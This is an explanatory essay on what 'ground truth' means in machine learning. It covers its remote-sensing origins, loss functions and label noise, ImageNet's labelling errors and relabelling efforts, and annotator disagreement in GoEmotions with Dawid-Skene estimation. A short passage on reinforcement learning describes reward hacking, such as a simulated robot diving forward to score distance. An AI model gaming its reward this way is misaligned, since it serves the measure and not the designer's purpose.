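# What counts as ground truth when a machine learns

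## How a learning system is trained against a target

In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer has written out in full. To train the program, its designers need a way to specify what a good result is. In supervised learning, they supply examples with the answers attached, such as photographs labelled with the names of the objects in them or medical scans labelled with diagnoses. In reinforcement learning, they supply a reward, a number that goes up when the program does well at a task such as a game. The *ground truth* is the data or rule that practitioners treat as correct when they train or test a system.

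"Ground truth" is rather a strong name for the answers used in training, because a learning system has no access to the facts behind them. If the answers are wrong, or are right answers to a slightly different question, training still pushes the system towards them. Where the answers came from largely determines how far they can stray from what the designers want and how anyone would notice.

### From field surveys to reference data

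Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, follows the Oxford English Dictionary in tracing "ground truth" to a poem of 1833, where it meant a fundamental truth. The technical sense comes from remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. Woodhouse could not find the first use in that field, but followed the term back to military reconnaissance. A CIA report of 20 February 1964 defines it in a footnote as finding out the actual state of the surface "in support of airborne remote sensor operations", while another from the month before uses it without explaining it. A few years later NASA held a meeting on the subject, recorded in *Earth Resources Program Ground Truth Session* (1967).

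In practice, ground truth meant observations that someone had made in person. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, describes how his group at Purdue University flew cameras and scanners over the university's experimental farm, then asked the agronomists what was growing in each plot, when they had sown it and how they had fertilised it. He also reports that the term was already falling out of favour, and he preferred "surface observations". He explains that collection errors had made some ground truth false, that there were often so many variables that it was unclear what the truth was, and that some of the data came from air photographs rather than from the ground.

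Ground truth moved towards machine learning when researchers began using field data to train classifiers as well as to check them. *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information for a Supervised Approach* (Joyce, 1978) gave NASA's instructions for collecting field data to train a computer to classify land cover in Landsat satellite images. In machine learning more widely, shared collections of labelled data took hold in the late 1980s. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes a repository, opened in 1987 by a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, that helped spread the practice of training on one part of the data and testing on another. It also describes TIMIT, a set of speech recordings divided in the same way and first released as a prototype in 1988. By Woodhouse's count, some 22,000 articles in computer science and engineering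 have since used "ground truth", compared with about 6,000 in remote sensing.

The meaning of "ground truth" has loosened. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, finds that some researchers use the term for the best available outside measure and others for whatever labels the labellers assigned, while a third group rejects a single standard and treats disagreement between labellers as useful information. In image retrieval, Santini (2006) had already objected to a "strong ground truth", a set of categories supposedly valid no matter who does the categorising. Woodhouse would replace the term with "accepted reference value", from measurement theory. That phrase fairly describes what a learning system gets, which is a value that people have agreed to treat as correct.

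### Fitting labels by minimising average loss

Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, begin with a task that has all the parts of supervised learning in it. A detector records deposits of energy, and the physicist wants to know whether an electron or a proton left them. Each example is a pair. The input $x$ is a list of sensor readings, and the label $y$ is the answer attached to that example, here 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. (These labels come from a simulator, which generated the readings and therefore has a record of the particle it started from.) A neural network, which is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, turns $x$ into a prediction $f(x)$. A loss function $L$ scores how far the prediction lies from the label. Training means adjusting the numbers until the average loss over the $n$ examples is as small as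 possible:

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i,\,f(x_i)\big)$$

The computer adjusts the numbers in small steps. At each step, it works out which slight change to each number would lower the average, makes all of those changes, and repeats the process.

This formula contains inputs, predictions and labels, but no term for electrons. Designers can build in what they know about the world only through the examples, the choice of $L$ and the kind of function they fit.

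The designers want a small loss on new cases, measured by the *expected* loss $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[L(y,f(x))]$, the average over every pair that the source of the data could produce. They have only a sample, so they minimise the average loss on the sample and hope that the two averages are close. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the difference the generalisation gap. A large gap usually means that the system has fitted accidents of its particular examples, which is called overfitting.

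### What the best possible predictor returns

Inputs that look the same often have different labels, but the network must give one output for all of them. If the sample is enormous and the network is flexible enough to represent any function, that output depends on the loss.

Five car journeys with the same recorded inputs (route, hour, weather) might last 20, 21, 22, 25 and 62 minutes. The best single prediction $c$ for these labels depends on the loss. Under squared error, $(y-c)^2$, it is the mean, 30 minutes. The average squared error equals the variance of the labels plus $(m-c)^2$, where $m$ is their mean, and only the second term depends on $c$, reaching zero when $c=m$. Under absolute error, $|y-c|$, the best prediction is the median, 22 minutes. Raising the prediction slightly moves it away from every label below it and towards every label above it by the same amount, so the total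 error is lowest when equal numbers of labels lie on either side.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how badly the choice of score can mislead people who compare forecasts. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew the process and its current volatility predicted the true mean each day, an optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. Under squared error the statistician did best, with an average of 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61 and the optimist's 22.73. Under absolute error the pessimist did slightly better than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. Under relative error, the size of the miss divided by the forecast, the optimist did best. The prices were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean, so a perfect forecast of the mean was a poor forecast of the median. Gneiting advises telling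 the forecaster the score beforehand, or naming the quantity wanted and picking a score that suits it. No such score exists for some quantities, including conditional value-at-risk, which banks use to measure their exposure to very bad outcomes.

Systems that predict categories are usually trained with log loss, also called cross-entropy. The system outputs a probability for each possible label, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label. For each input, the best predictor under this loss returns the conditional distribution of the labels, which is the share of such inputs that carry each label.

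A small example makes the consequence plain. Of 100 inputs that the system cannot tell apart, 70 carry the label A and 30 the label B. If the system outputs probability $q$ for A, its average loss is

$$-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this expression is zero where $0.7/q=0.3/(1-q)$, which gives $q=0.7$ and a loss of about 0.61. The loss is 0.69 at an output of 0.5, 0.76 at 0.9, and 1.39 at 0.99.

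Those 30 B labels could have several causes. All hundred things may be A, and the labellers made thirty mistakes. Seventy may be A and thirty B, but the inputs lack the detail needed to tell them apart. Or the question may have no settled answer, and three people in ten choose B. In each case, the loss is lowest when the system gives A a probability of 0.7. If the B labels are mistakes, a system that gave A a probability of 0.99 would have more than twice the loss of one that gave 0.7, and further training would move it away from the truth.

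These are *random errors*, meaning that nothing in the input predicts which examples have them. They do limited harm if the user only wants the likelier label, which is still A. If all thirty had instead fallen on photographs taken at dusk, and the input showed the light, the best predictor would output A for daylight and B for dusk, with complete confidence in both. A wrong label tied to a feature of the input is a *systematic error*, and a system can learn it like any other pattern.

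More labels bring the share of A in the sample closer to the long-run share that the labelling process produces, but they don't correct the labellers' mistakes. With 100 labels, the sample share will typically miss the long-run share by four or five percentage points; with 10,000, it will miss by about half a point. If labellers call three in ten As B, the output for an A will still be very close to 0.7 after a million labels.

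How designers collect examples also matters. Duarte and colleagues point out that a classifier learns how common each class is in its training set. Physicists often train on equal numbers of interesting and background events, although the interesting ones may be very rare in the experiment. If one event in a hundred is interesting, an output of 0.9 from such a classifier corresponds to a probability of only about 0.08. A physicist who knows the class frequencies in both the training set and the experiment can correct the output with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities.

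### Maximising expected reward

Reinforcement learning does without an answer for each input. The system, which the field calls an agent, acts in an environment over a series of steps. At step $t$ it is in some state, chooses an action according to a rule called its *policy* (written $\pi$), receives a reward $r_t$ and passes to another state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

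$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

The expectation averages over randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and it is as much a part of the target as the choice of loss was in supervised learning. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 3.5, so a policy does better by taking a reward of 5 immediately. With $\gamma=0.99$, the later reward is worth about 9, so the policy does better by waiting.

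An environment determines what happens next and what counts as success, two things that are easy to confuse. In chess, the rules settle both exactly. For a robot learning to walk in a simulator, approximate physics determines what happens next, and a formula written by an engineer defines success, perhaps as the distance covered before a fall. If the simulated floor has too much grip, the robot may slip on a real one even if the formula describes success well. If the physics is flawless but the formula measures only distance, a long dive forward may outscore a few careful steps, both in the simulator and on a real floor.

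Errors in a reward behave differently from errors in labels. Random noise that averages to zero does not change the expected reward, although it slows learning. An error that consistently over-rewards a particular behaviour does change it. In supervised learning the examples are usually fixed in advance, and wrong labels for dusk photographs spoil the predictions for dusk photographs. A reinforcement learner gathers its own experience and moves towards whatever is rewarded most, so an over-rewarded behaviour that was rare at first can become the main thing it does. This leads to *reward hacking*, in which the learner raises its reward in ways that do not serve the designer's purpose or that harm it.

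### From the intended target to the loss

Barocas and colleagues remark that a dataset implicitly determines which problem its users end up solving. The following terms distinguish the stages at which this happens. The *intended target* is what the designer wants the system to predict or bring about. The *training target* is the quantity the computer uses to calculate the loss or reward. A label records that quantity for one example, and the loss function computes a number from the label and the prediction. A training target is a *proxy* when it stands in for the intended target and can differ from it.

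Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, discuss a dataset of mushrooms that illustrates the whole chain from intended target to loss function. The intended target, for a forager, is whether a mushroom would make the eater ill. The training target is the classification in an Audubon Society field guide, which may be mistaken or out of date. The labels lose further information because there are only two, "edible" and "poisonous", and species of unknown edibility were grouped with the poisonous ones. That was prudent, but nobody recorded which species these were, so a system trained on the labels cannot distinguish species known to be poisonous from those labelled poisonous as a precaution. A loss function that counts all mistakes equally also penalizes labelling a poisonous mushroom edible no more than labelling an edible one poisonous.

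Two of the possible faults in a label need different remedies. If a typist enters "edible" for a species that the guide calls poisonous, anyone with a copy of the guide can find and correct the mistake. But if the guide itself is wrong about the species, a correctly copied label will also be wrong, and checking it against the guide won't reveal the error.

Even measurements made with instruments can be correct records of the wrong thing. Hoffer found that a two-hour difference was critical when his group compared water temperatures taken at the surface with readings from a thermal scanner overhead. The thermometer reading was accurate, but for the wrong time. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars that includes a crater only if there is one image from before it appeared and another from after. A recent crater was therefore left out if no spacecraft had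 photographed the spot earlier. A classifier that sees only the later image cannot distinguish such a crater from one in the catalogue, so, as with the 70 As and 30 Bs, it gets different labels for inputs that look the same to it.

The choice of categories can also change how difficult a task appears. In another Mars project that Högberg and colleagues recount, a classifier reached 74% accuracy on 14 types of terrain. After the investigators merged the types into five, a new classifier reached 92%. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether the people choosing a landing site could do without the finer distinctions. Barocas and colleagues give a similar case, a dataset from the 1994 American census used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. A standard model is nearly 93% accurate on women, against about 85% overall, chiefly because almost all the women in the data fall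 below that threshold and so are easier to classify.

Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction. They consider two objections, that some datasets simply record natural facts and that more data would solve the problem, and answer both by pointing out that different choices in making the dataset would have produced a different ground truth. This seems right, but it leaves open how much damage a given choice does. The damage varies enormously, and measuring it requires comparing the labels with something outside them.

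### Faults that training and test data share

The usual check on a trained system is a test set, labelled examples that its designers held back during training. Duarte and colleagues warn that the designers must not use the test set for any decision about the model, and should keep another set for those decisions. If they do this, the test set gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on new examples from the same source, and it detects overfitting well.

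A test set cannot expose a fault that it shares with the training data. Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, observes that ground-truth datasets define what a system has to learn and supply the measure of its performance. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs, 100 of them taken at dusk, and the labellers got every dusk photograph wrong in the same way as in the training set. A classifier that has learned the labellers' mistake but is otherwise correct scores 100%, while one that is right about every photograph scores 90%.

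The difficulty remains when every label is correct but the proxy and the intended target happen to agree throughout the data. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) notes that minimising average loss does not distinguish between predictors that behave identically on the data's distribution. A system that has learned the proxy will then get the same test score as one that has learned the intended target, and the two will behave differently only in use, on inputs of a kind absent from both the training and test data.

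In remote sensing, *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) simulates a classifier that is right 85% of the time and scores it against imperfect reference data. In one scenario, modelled on published maps of surface water, the reference missed a little under 5% of the water and wrongly added a little under 1%. When the reference errors tended to fall in the same places as the classifier's, the share of water that the classifier appeared to find rose from 85% to nearly 89%. Errors are likely to coincide when both sets of labels come from a similar process, for instance when people label a sharper image of the same ground. Reference errors can also be large. In one study of the Amazon that the article cites, experts agreed on primary forest 92.1% of the time and on second-growth forest 48.8% of the time.

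A reference produced in some other way, such as by a site visit, a different instrument, or a later outcome, can reveal a shared fault. According to *Ground Truth Sampling and LANDSAT Accuracy Assessment*, the key factor in any accuracy assessment is the method of establishing ground truth independently of the satellite data. But an independent reference has its own errors, and these mostly lower the measured accuracy. The drop can be drastic for a rare class, because most of the cases the reference marks as present may be its own false alarms, which a good classifier rejects. In the 2024 simulations, the apparent share of true cases found fell from 85% to 15%. A poor score against a new reference therefore does not show whether the classifier or the reference is at fault, so somebody has to check the cases on which the two disagree.

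## Photographs labelled by vote in ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted under the nouns that describe them. Researchers usually use the name for the version from a 2012 image classification competition, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The labels of the official test set are not public, so researchers usually test systems on 50,000 validation photographs. A system's score, called top-1 accuracy, is the share of those photographs for which its best guess matches the label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, find that this is still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, and that most researchers still calculate it from the 2012 labels.

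Several teams have checked ImageNet's labels, and their estimates of the share that are wrong range from about 6% to about 20%. The estimates vary this much even though photograph labels should be among the easier kinds of ground truth to check, since anyone can look at a photograph and judge whether its label is right. Much of the variation comes from disagreement over what a right label would be, which goes back to how ImageNet's creators built the collection.

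### How a search term became a label

ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with "chair" under "furniture". Among the 1,000 competition categories, Barocas and colleagues count 118 breeds of dog but only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). They attribute the number of dog breeds partly to researchers' interest at the time in telling many similar categories apart.

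For each category, ImageNet's creators queried several search engines with its synonyms, added the name of the parent category, and repeated the queries in other languages. The searches for whippets included "whippet dog", according to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020). Every photograph returned was already labelled with the category being searched for.

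About 49,000 workers from 167 countries then filtered the results on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. A worker saw the description of one category, with a link to Wikipedia, and a grid of candidate photographs. The worker picked every photograph that contained such an object, even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Several workers judged each grid, and the creators kept a photograph if a large enough majority had picked it, with a separate threshold for each category.

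Workers only had to say whether a photograph contained one named thing, and they did not know what the other 999 categories were. Someone who sees a school bus and is asked whether it is a passenger car may well say yes. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill".

Tsipras and colleagues measured how leading the question was. They took 10,000 validation photographs, ten from each category, and asked new workers the original question about a range of labels suggested by image classifiers. For nearly 40% of the photographs, the workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's own. Workers often accepted as many as ten labels for a photograph in which they saw a single object. When they saw the likely labels side by side and had to choose, they accepted far fewer.

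The vote could therefore keep photographs of bicycles out of the whippet category, but it was poor at filtering out other thin dogs. For fine distinctions, such as those among ImageNet's 24 breeds of terrier, the label depends mainly on what the search engine found. That isn't always bad. Beyer and colleagues point out that the animal labels draw indirectly on expert websites, and when they relabelled the animals they counted the old label as an extra vote.

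### What the vote threshold changes

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the whole procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to see whether classifiers would do equally well on a new test. They gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals, gave workers nearly the same task as before, and assembled a test of 10,000 photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. The models' ranking hardly changed, and the better ones tended to lose slightly less. If years of tuning to the old test photographs had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most.

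The team then built three test sets from a single pool of photographs, removed wrong labels by hand, and varied only how popular a photograph had to be with the workers. In one set, an average of 73% of workers had picked each photograph, close to the 71% the team measured for the original test, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original. Models scored 3.2 points lower than on the original in the set averaging 85%, and 2.1 points higher in the set averaging 93%. The vote threshold moved accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the range that separated nearly all the neural networks in the study, even though it looks like a matter of quality control.

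Later work complicates the comparison with the original test. Beyer and colleagues cite a study that traced the drop to a statistical bias the replication had accidentally introduced. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new labels are wrong, despite the check by hand.

### One label for several objects

Because workers ignored everything except the named object, a photograph of a desk could enter ImageNet as "monitor", "computer keyboard" or "mouse", depending on the search that found it. Tsipras and colleagues asked workers to identify every object in their 10,000 photographs and to say which was the main one. Of these photographs, 2,156 contained objects from two or more categories, and in 650 of those, most workers chose a main object other than the labelled one. In many photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, the most prominent thing is a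 military uniform, also an ImageNet category.

Classifiers scored at least 10 points lower on photographs with several objects. The gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues accepted the name of any object in the photograph, which suggests that the classifiers were marked wrong for recognising an object other than the labelled one.

Some categories overlap so much that no one could tell them apart from a photograph. ImageNet has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", both "laptop" and "notebook", and two categories called "maillot". None of the classifiers that Tsipras and colleagues tested did much better than chance at distinguishing some such pairs. A classifier that answers "notebook" for a photograph labelled "laptop" is marked wrong, even though more careful workers could not have settled which label was correct.

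### Random flips and learned habits

The damage that wrong labels do depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose that a classifier has to tell wolves from dogs, and that a fraction $e$ of the labels, picked at random, are flipped. If a given photograph has probability $p$ of showing a wolf, the probability that its label is "wolf" is

$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e = e+(1-2e)\,p$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, this exceeds one half exactly when $p$ does. So for each photograph, the best classifier for the flipped labels picks the same animal as the best classifier for correct labels. Only its probabilities change, moving towards one half as they did with the 70 As and 30 Bs.

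The same formula gives the score of a model tested on flipped labels, with the model's true accuracy in place of $p$. A model that is right 95% of the time, tested on labels with 6% random flips, scores $0.95\times0.94+0.05\times0.06=0.896$, or 89.6%. The second term covers photographs on which the model and the label are both wrong and so agree. A perfect model scores 94%. Random flips narrow the gaps between models' scores, but with enough test photographs the models still rank in the right order.

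Now suppose the 6% of labels that are wrong all belong to photographs of huskies in snow, which the labellers mistook for wolves. A model that has learned to call these huskies wolves, and is right about 97% of the other photographs, agrees with the labels on $0.06+0.94\times0.97$, or 97.2%, of the test.

| Model | Truly right | Score with 6% random flips | Score when snowy huskies are labelled wolves |
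|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Errors unrelated to the labels' errors | 95.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Has learned the labellers' habit | 91.2% | 86.2% | 97.2% |

The model with the lowest true accuracy gets the highest score in the last column, so a researcher who had only the labels would choose that model.

A pattern of mistakes can do harm even when it isn't tied to something as visible as snow. If labellers call 30% of wolves dogs but never call a dog a wolf, an animal is more likely to be labelled "wolf" than "dog" only when $p$, the probability that it is a wolf, exceeds $0.5/0.7$, or about 0.71. The best classifier for those labels will therefore call an animal a dog even if it has a 60% chance of being a wolf. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) assume that mistakes depend on the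 true category, because people are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. They had people check suspected errors in ten widely used test sets and concluded that the errors were mainly systematic.

Random errors also do harm when the training set is finite, because a large network can memorise them. When Beyer and colleagues trained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, for ten times as long as usual, its accuracy on their corrected labels fell from 82.5% to 81.6%. The longer training helped once they had filtered out suspect training labels.

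### What classifiers learned from ImageNet's labels

Photographs labelled "desktop computer" nearly always show other things with categories of their own, most often a monitor and a keyboard. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a classifier that recognised everything in the picture, but chose among the valid names at random, would match the ImageNet label 29.9% of the time. Two of the best classifiers of 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time.

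High accuracy on one category proves little, because a classifier that said "desktop computer" whenever it saw one would do well on that category and badly on "monitor". But Beyer and colleagues compared the whole range of accuracies across 253 ambiguous categories, and the best classifiers beat the random chooser throughout. These classifiers must have picked up clues to which search had produced a photograph. Some of the clues, such as the size of the object in the frame, may be reasonable. But classifiers also did much better than chance on photographs whose label was not what people considered the main object, so other clues are harder to defend. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that a classifier can exploit the fact that uniforms are common in the "pickelhaube" photographs while the helmets are rare in the "military uniform" ones.

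"Pickelhaube" is at least a true description of those photographs. To find false labels, Northcutt and colleagues used a program to flag test examples whose recorded label was given a low probability by a trained model. Five workers then checked each flagged example, or each of a sample in the largest datasets. If fewer than three supported the recorded label, it counted as an error. The average error rate across the ten test sets, which included text and audio, was at least 3.3%. For ImageNet, the program flagged 5,440 photographs and the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the test set.

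That figure is a minimum, since the program could miss errors. Expert reviewers checked a sample of photographs that the program had not flagged, spending 67 seconds on each where the workers had spent five, and found fault with 16% of them. This raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%. In over half of those extra cases, however, the recorded label was valid but so was another. Excluding such cases, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of the labels are wrong.

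Northcutt and colleagues then asked whether the errors had led researchers to prefer the wrong models. The ranking of 34 classifiers was largely unchanged on the full corrected test, but it nearly reversed on the 1,428 photographs for which workers had agreed on a replacement label. NASNet, a large network that came first on these photographs by the old labels, fell to 29th by the new ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The team calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on a corrected test if the share of such photographs rose from about 3% to 9%. They tentatively suggested that large networks fit every pattern in the data more closely, including the labellers' mistakes.

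Part of this reversal may come from how the photographs were chosen. The program used ResNet-50's output both to flag ImageNet photographs and to suggest labels for them, and a photograph entered the group of 1,428 only if workers preferred the suggested label. This selection favours ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and any network that resembles it.

The 2026 re-annotation by Volkov and colleagues does not depend on one classifier in this way. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 photographs, working on groups of related categories and drawing a box around each object. They judged about 12% of the old labels wrong. Of the photographs with wrong labels, 2,763 had one valid label that differed from the old one, 1,387 had several valid labels that all differed from the old one, and 1,886 showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

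Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, a leading classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, alongside GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that accepts images. When a photograph's only valid label matched the old one, EVA-02 was right 96.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 80.9%. When the only valid label was a new one, EVA-02's accuracy fell to 35.6% and GPT-5.4's to 46.1%. The published scores imply that EVA-02 gave the old label, or a synonym, for roughly a third or more of the 4,150 photographs whose labels the annotators replaced, since its total on the old labels is higher than it could have earned from the other photographs alone.

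This is good evidence that classifiers learn ImageNet's mistakes, though it probably overstates the effect. The annotators were not wildlife experts, so some of the old labels that EVA-02 repeated may have been correct. They could also see other models' suggestions. In the later round of checking, these suggestions came from multimodal language models, which may have biased the new labels towards answers like GPT-5.4's.

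### Reviewing the mistakes of a strong classifier

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined every mistake that a strong classifier appeared to make. They used about 20,000 validation photographs for which an earlier team had checked the answers of 70 classifiers and recorded those it judged valid. Roughly a fifth of the photographs had more than one valid label. The classifier scored 96.3% and made 676 apparent mistakes, which a panel of five reviewed. In one case, it had answered "bagel" for a photograph of unbaked bagels labelled "dough". In another, it had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no other obvious sign of being one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of that city's taxis with the same car model and licence plate design.

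The panel decided that in 298 of the classifier's 676 original mistakes, or 44%, the answer was correct or unclear, or the recorded label was at fault. This raised the classifier's accuracy to 97.9%. The panel considered about 154 of the remaining 378 mistakes, or 40.7%, obvious to anyone who knew the categories.

A review of this kind can only raise a classifier's score, because the panel looked only at photographs on which the classifier and the labels disagreed. It missed any mistakes the classifier had learned from the labellers. If a husky in snow was labelled a wolf and the classifier also predicted "wolf", the panel would not have reviewed the photograph, and the prediction would still have counted as correct.

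### Relabelling as a remedy

Correcting the labels works well for simple mistakes. Volkov and colleagues replaced "pier" with "suspension bridge" and "cliff" on one photograph. On another, they changed "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", an almost identical-looking snake, after tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Better labels also improve classifiers. Beyer and colleagues removed about a tenth of the training photographs and changed the loss so that a classifier could give several labels to one image. After long training, ResNet-50's accuracy on their corrected test labels was 84.1%, compared with 81.6% without the changes.

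The method used to correct labels determines which errors it can find. Beyer and colleagues removed a training photograph when its label disagreed with the prediction of a classifier trained on the rest of the data. That should catch isolated errors, but it will miss a mistake common enough for the classifier to learn. To relabel the test photographs, they had six models propose labels and five people judge each proposal, then settled the result with a statistical estimate of each person's reliability. If all the models agreed with the old label, however, the team kept it without asking anyone, so any error the models shared with the old label remained. This happened for 25,111 of the 50,000 photographs. The new labels were still an improvement, and when judged against them, two classifiers were already slightly more accurate than the original ImageNet labels, at 90.5% compared with 90.0%.

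Volkov and colleagues had people look at every photograph and dropped the rule of one label per image, so a photograph of a desk can now have a label for everything on it. The annotators began by labelling every object they could find, but the labels depended on how far each of them zoomed in, so the rule became to label whatever stands out on first viewing. They also needed rules for toy guns and for faces in mirrors. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of the photographs have more than one label, compared with 21.6% for Tsipras and colleagues and 14.9% for Beyer and colleagues. All three groups used the same photographs or a sample of them, so the differences come from the instructions and methods.

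Annotators with clear instructions still miss things. The same group had relabelled 625 of the categories in an earlier study, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026). In one test, annotators reviewed difficult photographs where they had disagreed with the language model GPT-4o. When they saw the model's answer, they accepted it or added it to their own in about half the cases. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models label better together than either does alone, and that one pass is not enough to finish the labelling.

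Every round of relabelling has kept the 1,000 categories. A photograph that fits none of them is left out of the score, so a classifier gets no credit for recognising what it shows. Where the photographs in a category did not match its name, Volkov and colleagues preferred to change the name. WordNet defines one category as the grain-bearing spike of a cereal plant, but most of the photographs in it show corn, on the cob or in some other form. The "tiger cat" category contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. Rewriting a definition to fit such photographs makes the labels consistent, but it also lets the results of an old image search define the category.

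Högberg and colleagues would object, correctly, that relabelling replaces one constructed ground truth with another. Still, correcting a label that calls a suspension bridge a pier is an improvement under any sensible definition of either term. The objection is stronger for "tiger cat", because the annotators had to decide what the label meant before they could judge which photographs fit it. Their new definitions cover only the test photographs, and the training labels remain unchanged. Because the two sets differ in content, Volkov and colleagues warn that the definitions may not fit the training set.

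## Comments and sentences on which annotators disagree

A Reddit user wrote, "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five annotators picked the emotions the comment expressed from a fixed list. One picked excitement and joy, one approval and relief, one approval and desire, one admiration, and one gratitude. They would probably still disagree after rereading the comment, though a second look at a photograph often settles what it shows.

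The comment in Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* comes from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". According to *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), three people read each comment, and two more read it if no emotion had two votes. Before training a classifier, the team dropped every emotion that only one person had picked. "Approval" had two votes, so it became this comment's only label, although three of the five annotators had not picked it.

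### What the vote discards

The two-vote rule discarded six of the annotators' eight choices. A strict majority vote would have discarded all eight, because no emotion had three votes.

The surviving label also hides how far the annotators agreed. All seven of the emotions they named are positive, and Demszky and colleagues have a coarser scheme in which every positive emotion counts as joy. Under that scheme the five agree completely. As with the terrain of Mars, the number of categories affects how hard the task looks. The team's classifier had an average F1 score of 0.46 on the full list and 0.64 on the coarser one. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed emotions and false alarms.)

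Kucharski scored each annotator's individual ratings against the consensus labels. The classifier scored 0.46, higher than 87% of the annotators. He concludes that it had learned, at best, the researchers' rule for combining the ratings, and no general understanding of emotion. The comparison favours the classifier. An annotator who sees relief where nobody else does loses points, while a classifier trained on the consensus learns which emotions a second annotator will usually choose too. These tend to be the ones signalled by particular words. "Thanks" is a strong sign of gratitude, on which the annotators agreed well and the classifier scored 0.86. Few words signal grief as clearly, and the annotators agreed poorly on it. The classifier, which had seen very few examples of grief, scored zero on it.

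Demszky and colleagues left about 4,000 comments out of training because no two annotators chose the same emotion for a given comment. But they published every annotator's ratings for the whole collection, so other researchers can combine them differently.

### Estimating each annotator's errors

A vote gives every annotator equal weight, even if one is careful and another is guessing. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They were working with patient records, where nobody may know the true value of an entry.

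Their model gives each annotator an error table, which lists the probability of each answer for every possible true label. An annotator who often lets toxic comments pass, but rarely objects to harmless ones, has a high entry for answering "harmless" when the truth is "toxic" and a low entry for the reverse. Anyone who knew the true labels could fill in the tables by counting, and anyone who knew the tables could work out the likeliest true labels. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they estimated each in turn:

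1. Guess the true labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. From these labels, estimate how common each label is and fill in every annotator's error table.
3. From the tables, recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a program that combines crowd workers' answers, describes the same alternation between labels and tables.

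Suppose that annotators A, B and C each judge 1,000 comments as toxic or harmless. All three agree on 470. C disagrees with the other two on 210, B on another 210, and A on 110. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the answers are split evenly between toxic and harmless, so that one accuracy figure can replace a full error table.

Judged by the majority labels, A is right on 890 comments, and B and C on 790 each. Suppose A calls a comment toxic and the other two call it harmless. If it is toxic, A is right and the others are both wrong, which has probability 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.039. If it is harmless, A is wrong and the others are both right, which has probability 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.069. The chance that A is right is 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.069), or 36%. These probabilities replace the majority labels in the next pass.

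| Pass | A's estimated accuracy | B's and C's estimated accuracy | Chance that A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 79.0% | 36% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 74.6% | 46% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 73.2% | 50% |
| Final | 95.0% | 70.0% | 78% |

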